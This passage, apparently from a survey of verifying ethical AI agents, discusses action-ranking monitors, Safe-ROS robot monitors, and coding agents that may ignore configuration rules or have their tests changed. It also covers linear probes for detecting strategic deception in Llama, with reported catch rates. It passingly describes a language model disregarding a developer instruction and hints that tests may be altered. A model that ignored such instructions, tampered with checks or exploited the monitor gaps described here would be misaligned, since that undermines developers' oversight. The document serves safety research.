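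The paper also proposes using the ranker's verdicts to train the language model. A proof about the ranker does not apply to a model trained this way, because training can make an unwanted action rare without making it impossible. A trained model that made a million decisions a day and erred once in 10,000 would err about 100 times a day. The guarantee holds only if the ranker still checks each action before the system carries it out.

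*Safe-ROS* applies the fourth arrangement to robots. The design works best when stopping is safe. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a monitor on an aircraft without power has to choose a landing site, which requires the same ethical comparison that the agent makes in the earlier sections.

Coding agents, language-model systems that write and change software, pose a further difficulty. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and derived seven research questions for software engineers. One is how to turn ethical principles in an agent's configuration files into verifiable constraints on its behaviour. For instance, a developer may write "do not log personal data" in such a file, but the language model may not follow that instruction. An automatic check that rejects any code that logs a field marked "personal"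 would enforce the rule, at least for the marked fields. Cheong and colleagues recommend combining written instructions with checks and watching for changes to the tests.

They also argue that ethical concerns cannot be confined to a separate module. A coding agent that adds a feature also decides how long to keep users' data and whether the new screen works with a screen reader, which look like ordinary technical details. This is a problem for any design with a separate ethical governor, because the governor can assess only the choices flagged as ethical. The aircraft agent has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it compares harms only when its ordinary plans fail. A narrow task, such as choosing a landing site, makes it easier for designers to list the relevant choices in advance.

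Another approach is to look for something like beliefs inside the network. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict properties such as whether a statement is true or an answer is honest from the network's internal activity. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for deception on a version of the language model Llama. When the threshold was set so that the probes wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in the tests. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

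An engineer could use such a probe as a warning signal, but it can't replace B in a proof. When AJPF evaluates B(*uav*, *people_in_field*), it looks up the same stored fact that the agent's plans depend on. A probe gives an estimate that may be wrong, and the network may not use the detected state to choose an action. Even a perfect probe would leave the problem of covering every run, since a language model can receive a practically unlimited number of inputs.
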